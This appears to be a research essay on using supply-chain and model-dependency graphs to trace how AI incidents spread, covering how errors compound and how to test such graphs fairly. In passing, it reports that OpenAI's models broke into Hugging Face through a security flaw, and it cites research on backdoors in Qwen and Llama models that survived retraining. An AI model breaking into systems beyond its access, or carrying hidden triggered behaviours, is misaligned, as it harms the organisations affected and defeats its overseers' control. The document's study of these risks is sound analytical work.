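Takko and colleagues' score uses shared countries and industries as a substitute for actual business links. *Estimating the loss of economic predictability from aggregating firm-level production networks* (2023) tested a similar shortcut using data on almost all buyer–supplier links in Hungary, and found that industry-level networks badly misestimate how shocks spread between firms. If a supplier fails, a carmaker that depends on it may have to stop production while a competitor that doesn't can carry on, but an industry-level network gives both the same risk.

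For AI, the links that matter depend on what is spreading:

| What spreads | Links needed | Can incident reports supply them? |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a shared model | Model adapted from model; product built on model; organisation uses product | Rarely, since few name the model or version |
| A supplier's failure | Organisation depends on supplier, for which service, and whether it has a backup | Sometimes the supplier, seldom the backup |
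| A copied misuse | Incident uses the same method as an earlier one | Often, if they describe the method |

Misuse can spread by imitation between people who have no business link. A fraudster can read about a voice-cloning scam in another country and try it the next day. A graph of suppliers and customers would miss this. A graph that linked incidents by method would not show whether the second fraudster had copied the first or had the same idea independently.

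Some incidents spread between companies by routes that a map of supply contracts would not show. For example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face through an unknown security flaw.

### Can supply-chain maps provide the links?

An incident database could reuse links from maps that other researchers built for different purposes. *Ecosystem Graphs* (2023) was an early attempt to record which datasets, models and applications depend on each other, including applications built on ChatGPT. Two projects from November 2026 go much further.

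In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) extract relationships between organisations automatically. Every month, their program searches Google for deals and partnerships involving 36 AI model providers, and a language model reads the results. Each relationship has a type, such as investment or "provision" (one organisation supplying another), a direction, a date and a link to the source. After filtering, the graph has 4,520 organisations and 37,472 edges. A relationship reported in several months counts as several edges.

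The extraction looks accurate. Cen and colleagues checked 50 relationships by hand and confirmed 45. The sources for four others could no longer be checked, and the last was marked as proposed when it was already established. That is one error in the 46 they could check, but with such a small sample the true error rate could be above 10%. They checked the names, type and status of each relationship but not its direction, which is essential for tracing risk.

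Even when an edge correctly records who supplies whom, harm can spread in the opposite direction. The dataset records that OpenAI provides models to Google Cloud, because OpenAI distributes them there, but an outage at Google Cloud would harm OpenAI. Another edge runs from OpenAI to ByteDance, although according to its description ByteDance gets access through Microsoft's Azure. Anyone following the edge alone would overlook Microsoft as a point of failure.

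Coverage is a larger weakness. About 80% of the relationships appear in only one document, so missing one article often means missing the relationship. The searches are in English and can't find private contracts. The 15 most connected organisations are all among the 36 the search started with. They may well be the most important, but the method would tend to put them at the top even if they weren't, as Cen and colleagues acknowledge.

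The map also can't show how much each customer relies on a supplier. A company may use one supplier for a small experiment and another for its main product, and both appear as provision links. Together AI, a smaller provider, has 78 provision links but reaches 877 organisations within two steps, presumably because some of its links lead to much larger companies. Most of those 877 organisations might not notice if Together AI failed.

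In *Model Maps*, Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) trace models instead of companies. They recorded 2,778 dependencies by hand for 15 families of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products are built. A dependency might be a dataset used for training, an older model that generated some of the data, or a model that filtered it. Some chains of dependencies were nine steps long. The map for OLMo 3 alone has 681 nodes.

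These maps come with better evidence that problems can spread along the links. According to Hong and colleagues, Anthropic accidentally trained an early version of Claude 4 on false outputs from Claude 3, and the new model repeated the falsehoods. They also cite research in which backdoors (hidden behaviours that an attacker can trigger) planted in Qwen and Llama models survived further training.

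But a model map ends at the foundation model, so it omits the products built on that model and the hospitals and banks that use them. Developers also don't disclose some dependencies, so even careful manual work can't recover a model's full ancestry.

Combining the sources would cover part of the route from a flawed model to a person harmed. Model maps show the links between models, and the map by Cen and colleagues shows some of the links between well-known companies. Coverage is weakest at the last step, where the database would need to record which organisations use which product and version. That information would probably have to come from customers, suppliers or regulators.

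### How errors build up along a chain

Suppose a graph contains a chain of three edges: a start-up adapted its model from a larger one, a diagnostic product runs on the start-up's model, and a hospital uses the product. The larger model's flaw can reach the hospital by this route only if all three edges are correct. If errors are independent, the chance of that falls with each step:

| Accuracy of each edge | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 9 steps |
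|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 64% | 51% | 13% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 73% | 39% |
| 98% | 98% | 96% | 94% | 83% |

The same arithmetic applies to recall. A program that finds 80% of real edges will find all three edges in only 51% of real three-step chains.

The program is more likely to detect exposure when there are alternative routes. If the flaw could reach the hospital by two separate three-step chains, the program would find at least one of them 76% of the time. That may be enough for a user who only wants to know whether the hospital is exposed.

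Errors are unlikely to be independent, however. If a program confuses two companies with similar names, all the edges of both companies may be wrong. Errors do the most damage at well-connected nodes. Wrongly listing a small firm as a supplier to Google, for example, creates a false two-step chain from that firm to each of Google's customers.

Small errors in the strength of links also compound. If every link is 10% too strong, the estimated effect is 10% too large after one step and 33% too large after three (1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.33). *Estimating Network Spillovers under Dense Measurement Error* (Li, de Paula and Wang, 2026) studies this in economic networks, where many links may each be slightly wrong. It shows that collecting data on more organisations does not necessarily remove the resulting bias, because the number of possible links, and so of possible errors, grows faster than the number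 of organisations.

In one application, Li and colleagues estimated how US states' tax policies affect each other. A standard method produced a spillover effect above 1 in one version of the model, which implies that a small change would grow without limit as it passed from state to state. After they corrected the network for errors, the estimate fell below 1.

Their correction assumes that the true network has a simple structure, such as a few strong links on top of broad patterns shared by many members. That assumption may suit trade between industries, but it is less clear that it suits an AI graph, which has no measured link strengths and is missing many links.

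### Which results survive an incomplete graph?

Some uses of a graph need less accuracy than tracing a chain. Platig, Ott and Girvan (2013), in *Robustness of Network Measures to Link Errors*, simulated networks of 2,500 nodes, deleted some true links, added false ones and checked whether the most important nodes still looked important. They measured importance by how many links a node has, how often it lies on the shortest path between other nodes, and a measure that takes all paths into account.

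Missing links generally distorted the measures more than false ones did. In networks dominated by a few hubs, as the AI supply chain appears to be, the measures stayed closely correlated with their true values even when well over half the links were missing, but the list of the top 10% of nodes changed substantially. A few very large hubs can keep the overall correlation high while the nodes below them change rank. An analyst could therefore trust such a graph to show that Microsoft is more central than a small start-up, but not to decide which companies narrowly qualify for a list of critical suppliers.

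The pattern of missing data also matters. *The impact of partially missing communities on the reliability of centrality measures* (2017) found that rankings were generally more reliable when the missing nodes came from the same community than when they were scattered at random. This is mildly encouraging for a database that misses most companies in one country, though only for ranking the companies it includes. The exception was the shortest-path measure in hub-dominated networks, and an analyst might use that measure to look for bottlenecks.

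Forecasts of spread are much more fragile. Chandrasekhar, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2024) show in *Non-robustness of diffusion estimates on networks with measurement error* that missing even a tiny share of links can make a forecast far too low. The worst cases involve missing links that connect distant parts of the network. If the missing links are a random sample, forecasts can still be accurate.

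Suppose 50 hospitals share one set of suppliers and 50 banks share another, and a single contractor connects the two groups. A graph that lacks the contractor's link to the banks may contain 99% of all links, but a problem that starts in the hospitals will seem able to reach at most half the organisations. Links like this may be especially easy to miss, because a small contractor's deals rarely make the news.

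Chandrasekhar and colleagues also found that a small error in where the spread begins can greatly change its predicted path, even if the network is mapped perfectly. An extraction system makes this kind of error when it picks the wrong victim from a news story.

A database team can test how sensitive its results are to errors in the data. *Estimating the sensitivity of centrality measures w.r.t. measurement errors* (2017) lists six types of error: missing nodes, false nodes, missing edges, false edges, one node wrongly split into several, and several wrongly merged. Mistakes in entity linking cause the last two. The team could introduce each type at the rate found in its accuracy checks, repeat the calculation many times and report only the results that rarely change. For missing edges, it should remove shortcuts and the edges of little-known companies more often than random deletion would.

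### What would a fair test look like?

A fair test would predict incidents that haven't happened yet and compare the graph with simpler methods. For AI incidents, it could work like this:

1. **Freeze the database.** Save everything it contained on a certain date, such as 31 December 2026, including incidents and edges.
2. **Score every organisation.** Include those with no recorded incidents, since the test should show whether the graph can tell them apart from the others.
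3. **Wait six months, plus time for late reports.** Count only incidents in which the harm happened after the cut-off. An old case that reaches the news in March 2027 is not a successful prediction.
4. **Compare with past counts.** Build a baseline from each organisation's own past incidents and the recent overall total, with no edges. A measure of how much AI each organisation uses should go into both methods if one is available.
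5. **Compare with shuffled edges.** Randomly exchange suppliers between organisations, keeping the number of links each one has, and calculate the scores again. Repeat this many times.

Freezing the edges prevents an error. After a chatbot fails, journalists often report which company supplied it. If the program adds an undated edge for that supplier, organisations that had incidents will have more known suppliers than those that didn't, and the graph will seem to have predicted the failures.

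Shuffling is necessary because a graph can improve predictions even if risk does not spread along its links. Organisations with many links tend to be large and famous, so they appear in more news stories. A shuffled graph keeps the number of links each organisation has but changes which organisations are connected. Swapping suppliers only within the same country and industry also preserves some of the similarity between connected organisations.

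Suppose 100 of 1,000 organisations have an incident during the six months, and each method names the 100 it considers most at risk. The results might be:

| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Past counts only | 30 |
| Past counts and shuffled edges | 33 on average, usually 28–38 |
| Past counts and real edges | 36 |

The real graph beats the baseline, but many shuffled graphs do just as well, so this result would not be good evidence that the specific links matter. A score of 45 would be much more convincing.

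Even 45 would not distinguish contagion from a common cause. That distinction matters little to an insurer, which mainly needs to know that 20 customers could make claims in the same week. It matters more to a regulator deciding whether to impose safeguards on one supplier, because the regulator needs to know whether they would protect the supplier's customers.

Former customers could serve as a comparison group. They probably resemble current customers in many ways, but a new failure at the supplier should no longer reach them directly. If incidents rise after the failure among current customers but not among former ones, similarity becomes a less likely explanation. The dates and "ended" labels in the data from Cen and colleagues could help identify both groups, but companies rarely announce that they have stopped using a product, and some former customers may have left because they were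 already worried about its safety.
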